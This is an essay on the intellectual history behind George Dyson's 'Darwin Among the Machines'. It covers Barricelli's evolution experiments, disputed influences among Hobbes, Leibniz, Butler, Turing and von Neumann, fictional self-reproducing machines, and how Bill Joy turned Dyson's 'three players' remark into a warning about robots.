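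A virus would be a closer comparison than DNA in general. A cell's DNA contains the instructions for the machinery that copies it, but a spreadsheet contains no instructions for making computers or office workers and, like a virus, uses machinery that already exists. Dyson comes close to this comparison when he calls most software "parasitic (or symbiotic)".

Some programs do copy themselves, and Dyson could have given them more attention. In a 1971 letter to a journal, researchers at Bell Laboratories described Darwin, a game their colleague Victor Vyssotsky had invented ten years earlier, in which programs in the same memory tried to destroy each other and copy themselves. By the 1990s researchers had programs that copied themselves with errors and evolved. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes programs of this kind, which exist in a computer's working memory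 and which nobody designed. The objection fails completely for these programs, but they are laboratory experiments, and Dyson's claim is about ordinary commercial software.

Users choose ordinary software much as farmers choose cattle, and Darwin himself began with breeders. But programmers create the variations deliberately, so the problem of design remains. Dyson says that IBM's OS/360 operating system "evolved", though he also reports that it took five thousand programmer-years to write and debug.

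Barricelli's finding about crossing gives Dyson his best defense. If most evolutionary progress comes from new combinations of old parts, then programmers, who spend much of their time joining existing pieces of code, are doing something similar. Dyson made this point in 2000, when he described combining parts of two programs as the real source of creativity in both evolution and culture. This is a fair description of how programs get written, but a programmer picks a piece of code because it does what is needed, whereas the result of crossing two of Barricelli's patterns depended only on which numbers happened to be next to each other.

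This difference matters because Dyson wants to show that evolution is itself intelligent. If programs improve because programmers understand them, then good software is evidence of the programmers' intelligence. Dyson's definition of intelligence allows him to answer that programmers are part of the larger collective organism, but he could say the same about bridges or cookery books, so this would not make software special. His analogy is stronger for explaining which programs survive. Dyson says that some subroutines written at the Institute in the 1950s were still running forty years later. Nobody planned this, and they lasted because other programs kept using them.

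### Rediscovery

Barricelli published on his experiments in 1954, 1957, 1962, 1963 and 1972, and Bell described them in a 1972 book on computer games. Dyson therefore exaggerated when he told his Wake Forest audience that the work "was buried for forty years, until I found his papers", though he did find Barricelli's progress report for March 1953 in the Institute's archives. He also suggested that the Institute had kept the work quiet. The press was already writing about an electronic brain in Princeton, and he thought talk of artificial life would have embarrassed the trustees.

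A more likely explanation is that the first paper was hard to obtain and was written in Italian. It appeared in *Methodos*, a journal that closed in 1964, and Taylor and Bianchi (2026) say in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"* that copies are still hard to find. The abstract of their English translation, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), already contains his main argument of 1962, that selection alone cannot start an evolutionary process like the one in nature and that symbiosis may be what is missing.

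Barricelli never gave up on the idea. His last paper on it came out in 1987, in a University of Oslo report series that is also hard to find. Its title, given in Taylor (2022), *Barricelli's final paper on Artificial Life available here!*, refers to suggestions for evolving numerical organisms "capable of developing a language and technology of their own". Also in 1987, the American researcher Christopher Langton held the first conference on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computers and other artificial systems.

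Historians of the field now rate Barricelli highly. David Fogel, who works on evolutionary computation, published an article about him in 2006. Its abstract, copied in Alex's Notes' *Fogel:Barricelli*, calls him one of the pioneers of the subject and the 1954 paper "perhaps the earliest published record of an evolutionary simulation." Taylor and Bianchi agree that it was the first, as far as they know. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) begins the experimental history of digital evolution with Barricelli and the theoretical history with von Neumann. Taylor and Bianchi also have little doubt that the 1954 paper would have greatly influenced artificial life in the 1980s if people had known about it, which implies that he had little influence on the field. Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* (2014) still described him as largely unknown.

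Several people have since rerun Barricelli's experiments. Galloway recreated one, and Rhizome shows the result, with the organisms in different colours. Taylor (2026) rewrote the simulation in C++ while working on the translation. Ashford and colleagues, who worked on theirs at a workshop in Copenhagen, confirmed that repeating patterns form from scattered random numbers. They also tried a two-dimensional version, which Barricelli had suggested but apparently never built, and found that it too organises itself into patterns that spread. They could not say whether his rules can carry out every computation that Turing's universal machine can.

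They are cautious about Barricelli's larger claims. They say he lacked the computing resources to check the lifelike properties rigorously, and they outline a test of self-repair but did not run it. They also did not measure how much crossing contributes compared with mutation. Dyson relies on Barricelli's finding about this more than on any other, but it still rests mainly on what Barricelli saw in his own runs in the 1950s.

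## Did these thinkers influence one another?

Some of them did, though often not in the way Dyson's story suggests. In the table below, a link counts as documented if a citation, letter, meeting or reading record connects the two people. This is a fairly low bar, since someone can cite a book and take little from it. "Joined only by Dyson" means two men had similar ideas but there is no known sign that the later one got his from the earlier.

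| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes to Leibniz | Leibniz endorsed Hobbes on reasoning in 1666 and wrote to him in 1670 and about 1674 | Documented |
| Hobbes to Butler | Similar ideas; Butler explained the origin of his machine writing without crediting Hobbes | Joined only by Dyson |
| Butler to Turing | Turing listed *Erewhon* in his 1950 paper and named it in a 1951 talk | Documented |
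| Turing to von Neumann, on the theory of automata | Von Neumann explained and credited the universal machine in several lectures | Documented |
| Turing to von Neumann, on the design of computers | Colleagues' later memories; no mention of Turing in the design reports | Likely, but disputed |
| Von Neumann to Barricelli | Barricelli was a visitor at the Institute in 1953 and used its computer | Documented for the machine, not for the ideas |
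| Butler to Barricelli | Similar ideas about evolution and intelligence | Joined only by Dyson |

### From Hobbes to Leibniz and Butler

Leibniz's letters to Hobbes are weaker evidence of influence than they look. In the extracts in Progressive Geographies' *Fanmail* (2010), Leibniz, then 24, tells Hobbes that he has read most of his works and has profited from few others as much. But he is praising the political writings, and in the second letter he singles out *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes's first published book on politics. Neither extract mentions reasoning or machines. Electronic Enlightenment's *Letter listing for 1670–1679* dates the first letter to 23 July 1670 (13 July in England). That letter may never have reached Hobbes, and nobody has found a reply.

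Better evidence comes from a passage written four years earlier, in 1666, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* reproduces. In it, Leibniz wrote that Hobbes had "rightly stated that everything done by our mind is a computation". He then extended the idea by comparing the plus and minus signs of algebra to "is" and "is not" in a statement. On this view, saying that snow is white adds one name to another, and saying that snow is not black subtracts one. In 1679, the year of his note on the marble machine, Leibniz was still looking for a way to do reasoning with numbers.

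But Leibniz rejected the claim Dyson most needs from Hobbes, that a mind is only matter in motion. Around 1700 he attacked "the wicked doctrine" of those who follow Epicurus and Hobbes in thinking that the soul is material. He also said that Hobbes explained feeling as a reaction "like that of an inflated balloon". *Leibniz on Hobbes's Materialism*, which includes both remarks, presents him as a close and serious reader of Hobbes, so he understood the view he was rejecting. He accepted Hobbes's idea that reasoning is a kind of arithmetic, but held that an immaterial mind does it.

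Butler twice explained where his writing about machines came from. He mentioned Darwin, Bishop Butler's *Analogy* and his own reasoning about a clockwork mouse, but did not credit Hobbes. The mouse resembles Hobbes's watch, but by the 1860s the idea that a body is a mechanism was more than two centuries old and had many defenders, so Butler need not have got it from *Leviathan*.

### From Butler to Turing

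Turing certainly knew *Erewhon*. He listed the three chapters that make up "The Book of the Machines" in the references of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), although he dated the book 1865 instead of 1872. In a talk the next year he argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, and he referred his audience to *Erewhon*.

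Butler's influence on Turing is documented but narrow. Turing took from him the idea of machines in charge, though Butler said he did not hold that view when he wrote Erewhon. Nothing suggests that Turing took any ideas about evolution from him. In his 1948 report, Turing had already compared intelligence to a search for good combinations of genes, and he could have learned about natural selection from any biology textbook.

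### Did von Neumann get the computer from Turing?

Historians argue more about whether von Neumann got the idea of storing instructions and data together from Turing than about any other link between these thinkers. Turing's universal machine of 1936 read its instructions from the same tape it worked on. ENIAC, the first large American electronic computer, did not keep programs in its memory, so people had to move cables and set switches for each new job. Von Neumann's "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" (1945) described a successor that would hold instructions and data in one large memory, and the designers of the first modern computers all drew on it.

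Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, argue that Turing influenced von Neumann. Their best evidence comes from Stanley Frankel, a physicist who worked with von Neumann at Los Alamos. Frankel recalled that in about 1943 or 1944 von Neumann urged him to study Turing's paper and insisted that the basic idea was Turing's. Frankel thought of von Neumann as the computer's midwife and was sure he would never have called himself its father. Bigelow, von Neumann's chief engineer at the Institute for Advanced Study, called the universal machine "the germinal idea", and von Neumann gave his engineers Turing's paper to read. In a 1946 letter to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, von Neumann wrote of "the great positive contribution of Turing".

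Others found the claim absurd. Moshe Vardi, editor of the main journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, called it "simply ahistorical", and Copeland answered him in HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013). The historian Thomas Haigh gave the fullest reply in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014). He objects that Copeland often relies on what people remembered many years later, and suggests comparing the two documents instead.

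The First Draft has numbered memory locations and instructions made up of an operation followed by an address, neither of which appears in Turing's paper. Turing never described a machine that alters its own instructions, although some people say that von Neumann took the idea of a program that can rewrite itself from him. Von Neumann let EDVAC change the addresses in its instructions but not the operations. He also didn't need Turing for the idea that one machine could do different jobs, since Charles Babbage had it in the nineteenth century and von Neumann knew of several computers that took their instructions from paper tape. Haigh argues that the First Draft would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except perhaps for the notation. He also criticises Dyson for writing in *Turing's Cathedral* as if the computer builders of the 1940s had set out to build Turing's abstract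 machine.

Copeland and Proudfoot also emphasise Turing's two years at Princeton, from 1936 to 1938. Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, found very little contact between Turing and von Neumann in that time. Von Neumann had given up logic after Gödel published his results. When Turing gave a talk on his paper, hardly anybody came, and only two people asked for copies of the paper. Von Neumann did recommend Turing for a fellowship in 1937, but for his work in other branches of mathematics, and he later offered Turing a job as his assistant, which Turing turned down.

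Turing did not treat the universal machine as something to build. In 1937 he worked on an electric multiplier, and in 1939 he began a machine of wheels to help with calculations about prime numbers, modelled on a tide-predicting machine in Liverpool. The universal machine played no part in either project. Corry concludes that if the first modern computers seem to embody the 1936 paper, this is "mostly a result of hindsight".

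Haigh's collaborator Mark Priestley has since found the text of three lectures on computing that von Neumann wrote in 1945. Von Neumann describes the universal machine accurately and calls the idea "simple and neat", so he knew it well in the year of the First Draft. But he warns that the comparison with a real computer fails because "one cannot wait for the machine to go all eternity" for an answer. He then spends more than twice as long on networks of idealised neurons. Haigh and Priestley take this as a sign that he did not learn how to design a computer from Turing's idea. The historian Edgar Daylight, who posts as egdaylight, replies that a yes or no answer about Turing's influence is too simple, because people cannot put everything they know into writing.

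Haigh is probably right about the design, since nobody has pointed to an important part of it that von Neumann could only have got from Turing. But Turing's proof may have given him confidence that one fairly simple machine would be enough, so "likely" seems a fair description. A 1946 report by von Neumann, Burks and Herman Goldstine gives some support to both sides. They say that formal logic easily shows that adequate codes exist, and Burks later confirmed that they had the universal machine in mind. But they then say that the "really decisive considerations" in choosing a code are practical.

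This dispute weakens Dyson's 1997 story less than it weakens *Turing's Cathedral*, because the earlier book depends more on the self-reproducing automaton than on EDVAC. In his 1949 Illinois lectures, von Neumann openly credited Turing with the principle that his automaton's constructor relies on, that any extra complexity can go into the instructions.

### From von Neumann and Butler to Barricelli

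Dyson told his Wake Forest audience that Barricelli was one of the first people von Neumann brought to the computer project. Von Neumann gave him a place to work and five kilobytes of memory, but that doesn't mean the experiments were von Neumann's idea. Barricelli had published his version of symbiogenesis in 1947, a year before von Neumann's Pasadena lecture. His numbers also work differently from the self-reproducing automaton, since they carry no description of themselves and have no constructor to read one. Barricelli was at the Institute around the time von Neumann lectured on automata in Princeton, so he probably heard something about the work, but Dyson's excerpts contain no record of the two men discussing it.

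The link between Butler and Barricelli is a resemblance that Dyson noticed. In the excerpts, Dyson reasonably describes Barricelli as "echoing" Butler's question about whether chance variation is enough. But he also writes that Barricelli "reintroduced" Butler's claims about the intelligence of species, which suggests that Barricelli got them from Butler. Dyson quotes nothing from Barricelli that refers to Butler.

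### Predicting the present

In the 2000 talk, Dyson also said of his method, "I'm not a futurist; I'm a historian." He looks for people who "predicted the present", especially those ignored at the time. He argued that there is some chance such insightful people also saw a little way into our future. He compared this to travelling in the wilderness, where you look back to see which way you came so that you don't get lost.

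Dyson chose his prophets knowing how their predictions had turned out. Suppose a thousand writers each make ten yes-or-no guesses about the future by tossing a coin. On average, about one of them will get all ten right, and that writer's next guess will be no better than anyone else's. To tell foresight from luck, one would have to count the wrong predictions too. Butler's telegraph letter contains a correct prediction, about the wool sale, and a wrong one, about the ice.

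Dyson said in the same talk that "You cannot predict a branching process". That is true, but it also counts against looking backwards for guidance. Anyone who traces a tree from one twig down to the trunk follows a single line, however many branches the tree has. In the same way, tracing the internet back to Hobbes makes history look as if it was heading towards the internet, because it leaves out all the other branches.

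The historian Quentin Skinner made a more general criticism in his 1969 essay "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas". He argued that historians often look for a modern doctrine in old books, treat a passing remark as an early version of it, and praise the author for nearly reaching it. One of his examples is the debate over whether Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer, held the doctrine of the separation of powers. That doctrine began about two centuries after Marsilius died, so he could not have meant to contribute to a debate about it. Skinner used the word "prolepsis" for a related mistake, in which a historian confuses an old work's importance for us with what its author meant by it.

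By this standard Dyson can say that Hobbes's line about "artificiall life" matters to people who now study artificial life, but not that Hobbes predicted digital computation, because Hobbes was writing about something else. Dyson makes a similar slip when he reads out a passage from Butler about a cunning that works from within living things, then comments, "So he was saying what I'm saying". Butler was arguing against Darwin about where variations come from, whereas Dyson was talking about a larger intelligence in evolution, which he extends to machines and networks.

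Skinner also proposed a strict test for claims of influence. The two ideas must be alike, the later writer could not have found the idea elsewhere, and he must be unlikely to have thought of it on his own. Few of the links in the table would pass. Leibniz's early use of Hobbes and von Neumann's use of the universal machine in his theory of automata come close, since each man named his source.

The missing links between these thinkers would matter little if Dyson were only collecting similar ideas. A writer can compare Butler and Barricelli without claiming that one learned from the other, just as a naturalist can compare the wings of birds and bats. The missing links could even help Dyson, because an idea that several people reach separately may come from the subject itself rather than from a passing fashion. But that argument requires the ideas to be the same, and a historian looking for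 resemblances will tend to find them.

Dyson mostly claims only that these thinkers' ideas resembled one another. He calls them a collection of heretics, which doesn't imply a chain of teachers and pupils, and his word "echoing" is consistent with that. But he sometimes goes further, as when he uses the word "reintroduced" or makes the causal claim that the pamphlet war over Hobbes prepared the way for Darwin.

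### The same idea, told through fiction

Taylor and Dorin trace the idea of self-reproducing and evolving machines up to the 1950s, but discuss almost entirely different people than Dyson does. They start slightly before Butler, with Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator is awed by "machines making machines" in Manchester. After Butler, most of their examples come from fiction.

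The most striking figure is Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist. Around 1867 he gave a talk to a discussion club in Cambridge about an imaginary machine with a brain made of wheels connected by bands. Whenever two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. Marshall added that the machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep going longest, and natural selection would then be "in full operation".

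Marshall's paper gives a clearer account of machine evolution than the 1863 letter, in which people do the selecting. It had almost no influence because it was not published until 1994. If Dyson's method is to find people who were right but were ignored, Marshall fits it well, but his case also shows that a thinker can be right without being part of a tradition.

In George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), a character is asked where he got his ideas about self-reproducing machines and answers that they "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs". Butler thought Eliot had copied *Erewhon*, but Taylor and Dorin say that the truth is more complicated. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work. In his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and grow feeble while a worldwide machine looks after them, until its repair system breaks down.

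The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) do most of the work of making more robots, but they depend on a secret written formula. When they rebel, the last humans try to bargain with the formula. Taylor and Dorin compare this to a fight over the robots' DNA. The formula also resembles the instruction that von Neumann's automaton would need 28 years later, but the resemblance alone does not prove influence.

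American magazines then spread the idea widely. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines design their own successors, and each generation improves on the one before. Campbell's story contained much of I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion more than thirty years before Good's 1965 paper. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed in 1929 that people might live in hollow globes ten miles across in space. The globes would build other globes, grow different from one another and compete for sunlight and asteroids, until some colony left the solar system.

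Skinner's criticism also applies to Taylor and Dorin's history. They chose a modern topic and searched for it in early works, mostly in English, and they write that these works "strongly foreshadow" current interest in the singularity, the idea that machine progress will escape our control. Apart from Butler's influence on Forster, most of the links they draw are resemblances rather than evidence of influence. But they claim less than Dyson does. They group writers by what each expected to happen to people, and they do not argue that any of them was right.

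Their history better explains how the fear of being replaced by machines became familiar. By the time Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in 1951, novelists and magazine writers had been retelling versions of its story for decades, so he could expect an audience to follow him. Dyson's history better explains how machine evolution became something people could define exactly and try out. That required a universal machine, a theory of self-reproduction and a working computer, none of which came from fiction. His account explains less about the popular side of the idea, since after Butler it is mostly about mathematicians and engineers. The only documented link between the literary and mathematical histories is Turing's two references to *Erewhon*, which concern machines taking over, not evolving.

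## How did Dyson's remark about nature and machines become a warning?

In his book, Dyson wrote little about machines taking control, an idea Turing connected with *Erewhon*. He expected people and machines to grow together into something larger, and when he talked about danger he usually meant people losing their own abilities. But in April 2000, *Wired* published an essay in which the computer designer Bill Joy quoted a remark from the book's preface as a warning about robots.

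### What Dyson was afraid of

Andrew Leonard's October 1997 article for Salon gives a good idea of how Dyson saw the danger when the book came out. Leonard quotes Butler on people becoming slaves to machines and says that in Dyson's view Butler misses the point, because we "could well be partners". Dyson's own remarks were more detached. He said that whether it is good or bad for people to become part of a larger organism "completely depends on how you look at it". He attributed the fear of machines to loyalty to our own form of life, and compared it to how Americans feel about foreigners and Earthlings about Martians. He did say that we "ought" to feel threatened, but it is hard to tell whether he meant that the fear is justified or only that it is natural.

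Dyson was much clearer about people becoming less intelligent. He argued that evolution gets rid of whatever is no longer needed, and his favourite example was that babies have more neurons than adults and shed the ones they don't use. This is an odd example, since children get cleverer as they shed neurons. His other example, kayaks, is better. He told Leonard that the tradition of kayak design was 10,000 years old and that people were in danger of losing it, which was partly why he repaired Inuit boats.

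In the Wake Forest talk, Dyson gave a better reason for the worry. He said that some intelligence is wired into the brain, but people learn most of it from their culture. Intelligence took millions of years of very difficult lives to develop, and it could waste away quickly if life became too easy. A culture can lose a skill in a generation or two, so this decline could happen without any change in the brain.

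His audience had a practical interest in the question, because every student at Wake Forest had a laptop. Dyson liked the small, inventive teaching projects he had seen there. He was afraid that the big textbook publishers would move in and make everything the same, and that computing would end up like television. AOL and Time Warner had announced their merger the week before. He worried less about big companies when the subject was the network itself. In *CODE*, a 1998 conversation with Brockman, Dyson said that people who worried about Microsoft's monopoly were more or less missing the point. He thought it mattered more that all the chips were running the same code and were now communicating, like the cells of an animal.

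Dyson also opposed banning research. He quoted John Wilkins, a seventeenth-century bishop who wrote a book on cryptography, a tool that criminals can use as well as honest people. Wilkins argued that "it will not follow that everything must be suppressed which may be abused", because no art or science would survive such a rule. Dyson applied this to cloning and genetic engineering, and said he hoped society would learn to tell the good uses from the bad.

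Dyson had "grave doubts" that he would live to see a machine on a desk that understood our jokes. He was wrong, since anybody can now ask a chatbot to explain one. But his doubt helps to explain why his book ignores the stand-alone robot mind, an omission Suber noted with approval.

### Three players at the table

The remark Joy quoted comes from the preface. "In the game of life and evolution", Dyson writes, "there are three players at the table: human beings, nature, and machines." He declares himself "firmly on the side of nature", then adds, "But nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines."

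The game probably comes from von Neumann's work on game theory. Susan Stepney (2003), in a review of the book, quotes a passage in which Dyson says that in von Neumann's universe "life and nature are playing a zero-sum game". In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the others lose. With two players there is no point in making an alliance, but a third player changes everything. In the simplest three-player game that von Neumann and Morgenstern analyse, each player secretly names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they each win half a point and the third loses a whole point:

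½ + ½ − 1 = 0

If no two players name each other, nobody wins or loses. Skill doesn't help, and all that matters is not being the one left out.

Read this way, Dyson's remark is bad news. Nature and the machines have chosen each other, and human beings will pay for it.

The passage that Stepney quotes suggests a friendlier reading. Dyson writes there that coalitions form at every level, between molecules, cells, neurons, organisms and even ideas, and that a species is a coalition that lasts. He adds that living things can perhaps also form coalitions with geological and atmospheric processes that people usually count as "on the side of nature, not on the side of life". So a player can change sides, and the winners absorb their partners more often than they beat them. Dyson also uses "nature" here for the non-living world that life plays against, whereas in the preface nature has a side of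 its own and seems to mean something closer to evolution.

The American publisher's description of the book, which Bookmate reproduces, supports this second meaning. It says Butler predicted that nature's intelligence would return to "claim our creations as her own". Butler doesn't say this in the 1863 letter, but it is a fair summary of Dyson's view that machines are escaping engineers' control and becoming wild. Stepney similarly describes Dyson as concluding that, just as people are mastering the natural world, they are building an artificial one that is even more complex and wild.

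Read this way, Dyson is partly making fun of himself, a kayak builder who sides with nature and then finds that nature is on the side of the computers. People who give warnings usually speak for whoever is in danger, but Dyson does not say that he is on the side of human beings.

Another line from the same few pages shows what was on his mind. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, says in *Many Species, One Mind* that Dyson drafted the introduction after the book was done, sitting on the deck of his workshop with a yellow legal pad. In it he asked whether we will remain one species or diverge into many, and whether we will "remain of many minds, or merge into one". Kelly combined the two questions into four possible futures:

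| | Many minds | One mind |
|---|---|---|
| **One species** | People improve their genes but remain separate individuals | Electronic links join people into one superorganism |
| **Many species** | Human beings branch into new breeds, some of them partly machine | The different breeds share a single mind |

People do not die out in any of these futures. Kelly called the last one the scariest, but after reading Dyson he decided it was the one to aim for. Dyson wrote to him that a lot of people would probably prefer many species with many minds, since variety is insurance against catastrophe. But he suspected that something in the universe makes species tend to diversify and minds tend to unify. He put the same two questions to the students at Wake Forest, connecting the first with genetic engineering and the second with computers.

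The book does have darker passages. In one, quoted by Cohen, Dyson says that as we merge into a collective intelligence, our own language and intelligence may take "a subsidiary role" or be "left behind". In another, quoted by Stepney, he says that under the rules of modern Darwinism "replicators will, in the long run, win", then adds that there is no law against changing the rules. A reader looking for a warning could have found one in these passages, though it would have been more about humans being absorbed than exterminated.

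### What Joy did with it

Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would soon become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a long argument. Joy found the argument troubling before he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it.

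Joy then read *Robot* by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. Moravec argued that species almost never survive a meeting with superior competitors. After the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, he wrote, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market robots would do the same to people, because robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He allowed that governments could tax the robots to keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

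Joy brings in Dyson much later, when he turns to robotics. He says the dream of robotics is that machines will do our work and give us back Eden. He then introduces Dyson's remark about the three players with the word "Yet" and the verb "warns". In the next sentence, Joy says that Moravec agrees, since Moravec believes we may well not survive the encounter with "the superior robot species".

The remark now appears between a mention of Eden and a mention of extinction, where it is hard to read as a joke. But Moravec and Dyson agree only that evolution will not favour us just because we are human. In Moravec's story, two separate groups compete for the same resources and the weaker one disappears. In Dyson's, they become parts of one organism, and the danger to each person is more like the danger to a cell in a body than the danger to Moravec's marsupials.

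Joy then moves further from the book. He expected computers by 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is what twenty doublings, one every eighteen months, would give. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that from there it was "only a small step to a robot species", by which he meant a robot that can make evolved copies of itself. He doesn't explain why the step is small. Von Neumann's automaton needed a store of parts and a machine to assemble them, and a robot would need mines and factories. Computing power alone provides none of these, although a clever enough robot might work out how to get them.

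Joy's robot is the kind of stand-alone machine that Suber said Dyson ignores. Joy also gives little weight to software spreading from computer to computer, which Dyson thought was the main form of machine evolution and already under way. Joy worked on computer networks for 25 years and had seen programs copy themselves out of control, but he calls this a nuisance that at worst "takes down a network". He feared copying in the physical world, by engineered organisms, robots and tiny machines.

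The passage by Kaczynski is closer to Dyson than anything Joy says about robots. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. Dyson says much the same about networks, as Butler did about machines in general. Kaczynski ends with a comfortable population that has sunk "to the status of domestic animals", much like Butler's horse and dog, although in Kaczynski's version a human elite owns them. Joy doesn't mention Butler, and these are only resemblances. Still, an argument about dependence disturbed Joy, and he had a book on that subject, but he took from it the one remark that sounds like it describes a contest.

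Joy does not use the book again. The rest of the essay is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology, the history of the atomic bomb and what to do next, and none of its fifteen notes cites Dyson. This is weak evidence about how closely he had read the book, because the notes don't cite Moravec's *Robot* either. The name Dyson appears twice more, but it refers to George's father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, who says that nobody had the courage to stop the bombing of Hiroshima and describes the glitter of nuclear weapons.

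Joy's proposed remedy was "relinquishment", giving up some technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. Three months earlier, Dyson had read out Wilkins's argument against suppressing whatever people might abuse. Joy could answer that Wilkins never faced anything that could copy itself and destroy the living world, and that is a good answer. But Joy used Dyson to support a case whose conclusion Dyson had just publicly argued against.

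In Joy's defence, he quoted the remark accurately and correctly described the book as a history, and the remark sounds ominous even in its original context.

### How the wording travelled

Others had made the remark firmer before Joy used it. Dyson wrote that he "suspects" nature is on the machines' side. In July 1997 Brockman, introducing Dyson's online excerpts, wrote that Dyson "finds" it so. The American publisher's blurb used "argues" and also advertised an "occasionally frightening" view of the network. Joy's "warns" went further in the same direction.

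Small differences in the wording help to show who copied from whom:

| Text | Date | Third player | Nature is on the side of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danny Hillis's review in Wired | June 1997 | "machine" | "machines" |
| Mateosian's review in IEEE Micro | August 1997 | "machines" | "the machines" |
| British publisher's description | 1998 | "machines" | "machines" |
| Slashdot's introduction to Cohen's review | September 1998 | "machine" | "machines" |
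| Joy's essay in Wired | April 2000 | "machines" | "the machines" |

Mateosian and Joy quote the remark in identical words, and their version is probably the one in the book. The British description, which the bookseller World of Books reproduces, omits "the" before the last word. Slashdot's introduction contains both of Hillis's changes, probably because its writer took the line from Wired, even though the reviewer had read the book. If so, the remark was already circulating separately from the book by 1998.

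Joy probably copied the line from the book, because his wording doesn't match Hillis's review. Hillis would have been a natural source for him too, since they were friends and Joy had flown to Los Angeles to discuss his worries with him over dinner. (Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them.) Joy could also have copied from Mateosian, whose review went out on a mailing list for people interested in computing and in a magazine for microprocessor designers like Joy. His wording doesn't show whether he used the book or Mateosian's review, and he gives no page number.

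Wired had printed the remark twice in three years, and the magazine changed in between. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), their reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid point out that Wired had spent most of a decade cheering for anything new and digital, and they call its move "from cheering to warning" an important moment. In 1997, a reader of Wired could enjoy the idea that nature was on the side of the machines, because the magazine was on their side too.

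After Joy, some writers took over his reading along with the quotation. A reply to Joy's essay on KurzweilAI, a website that Kurzweil founded, calls the remark a "grim assessment". That is reasonable for the remark as it appears in the essay, close to Moravec's example of the extinct marsupials, but it would be a strange description of the book, since Dyson told Salon that the result might be good or bad depending on how you look at it. Joy quotes the book word for word, so the wording can't show which of the two a later writer used. A gloomy framing is a better clue that the writer used Joy's essay, especially if the writer is answering Joy and says nothing else about the book.

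Brown and Duguid's argument is closer to Dyson's than Joy's is. They say that technology and society evolve together, that people can still affect the outcome, and that Joy considers only the technology. They compare his argument to a physicist's prediction in 1940 that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars, which ignored politics, cost and protest. Genetically modified crops also seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and wary shoppers held them back. Dyson also thinks that people and machines shape each other, but he says much less about people refusing technology.

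It is a useful correction to Joy and Dyson, but it applies best to products that companies have to sell to the public. Joy's worst case was something that spreads after a single release, whether or not anybody wants to buy it.

### Dyson's later view

Dyson's own tone became darker. In his 2019 essay "Childhood's End", he argued that the digital revolution has stripped people of much of their individual agency, according to Boing Boing's summary, *George Dyson: look to analog systems for autonomy and intelligence* (2019). He advised anyone seeking real intelligence, autonomy and control among machines to look at analog computing, which works with continuous quantities such as voltages instead of strings of digits.

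Dyson wrote about the three players again a year later in *Analogia*, whose British subtitle is "The Entangled Destinies of Nature, Human Beings and Machines". The Marginalian (2021) quotes the opening, in which he divides history into four epochs. In the first, people had only the tools and structures they could make by hand, and "Nature remained in control." By the fourth, nature and the machines are on the same side, and people are still involved but no longer in charge. Dyson now presents as history what he only suspected in 1997. Joy's "warns" fits this book better than the one he was quoting, though Dyson still does not expect a robot species to replace us. He thinks control has already passed to systems nobody directs, so gradually that hardly anyone noticed.

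## Did later AI risk writers get their quotations from Dyson?

Joy named Dyson's book when he quoted the remark about the three players, so his debt is easy to prove. Writers who quote Butler, Turing or von Neumann are harder to trace, because someone who finds a passage in Dyson can look up the original and cite that instead, as a careful writer should. Their citations would then look the same as those of someone who had never read Dyson's book.

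Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas about AI risk is the best text to test because it quotes both Butler and von Neumann. Its quotations probably don't come from Dyson, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Most well-known books on AI risk still need to be checked.

### How to recognise a secondhand quotation

A secondhand quotation is a passage that a writer has copied from a later book that quotes it, and not from the original text. Four kinds of evidence can reveal one. From strongest to weakest, they are:

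1. The writer cites the later book as the source.
2. The writer cuts the passage in the same places as the later book.
3. The writer repeats a mistake in the later book, such as a wrong word or date.
4. The writer chooses the same passages as the later book.

If a later writer cuts a quotation in the same place as Dyson, that is usually better evidence of copying from him than a shared mistake. Someone had to decide where to cut, whereas many people can pick up the same mistake from one bad copy of a text. Choosing the same passages is the weakest evidence, because the 1863 letter is only about 1,500 words long and has few striking lines.

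A clear case of citation comes from outside AI risk writing. Dickinson College in Pennsylvania runs a database about the American Civil War that also records events elsewhere in the world at the time, including the publication of Butler's letter. Osborne's entry, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, cites only pages 24–26 of Dyson's book.

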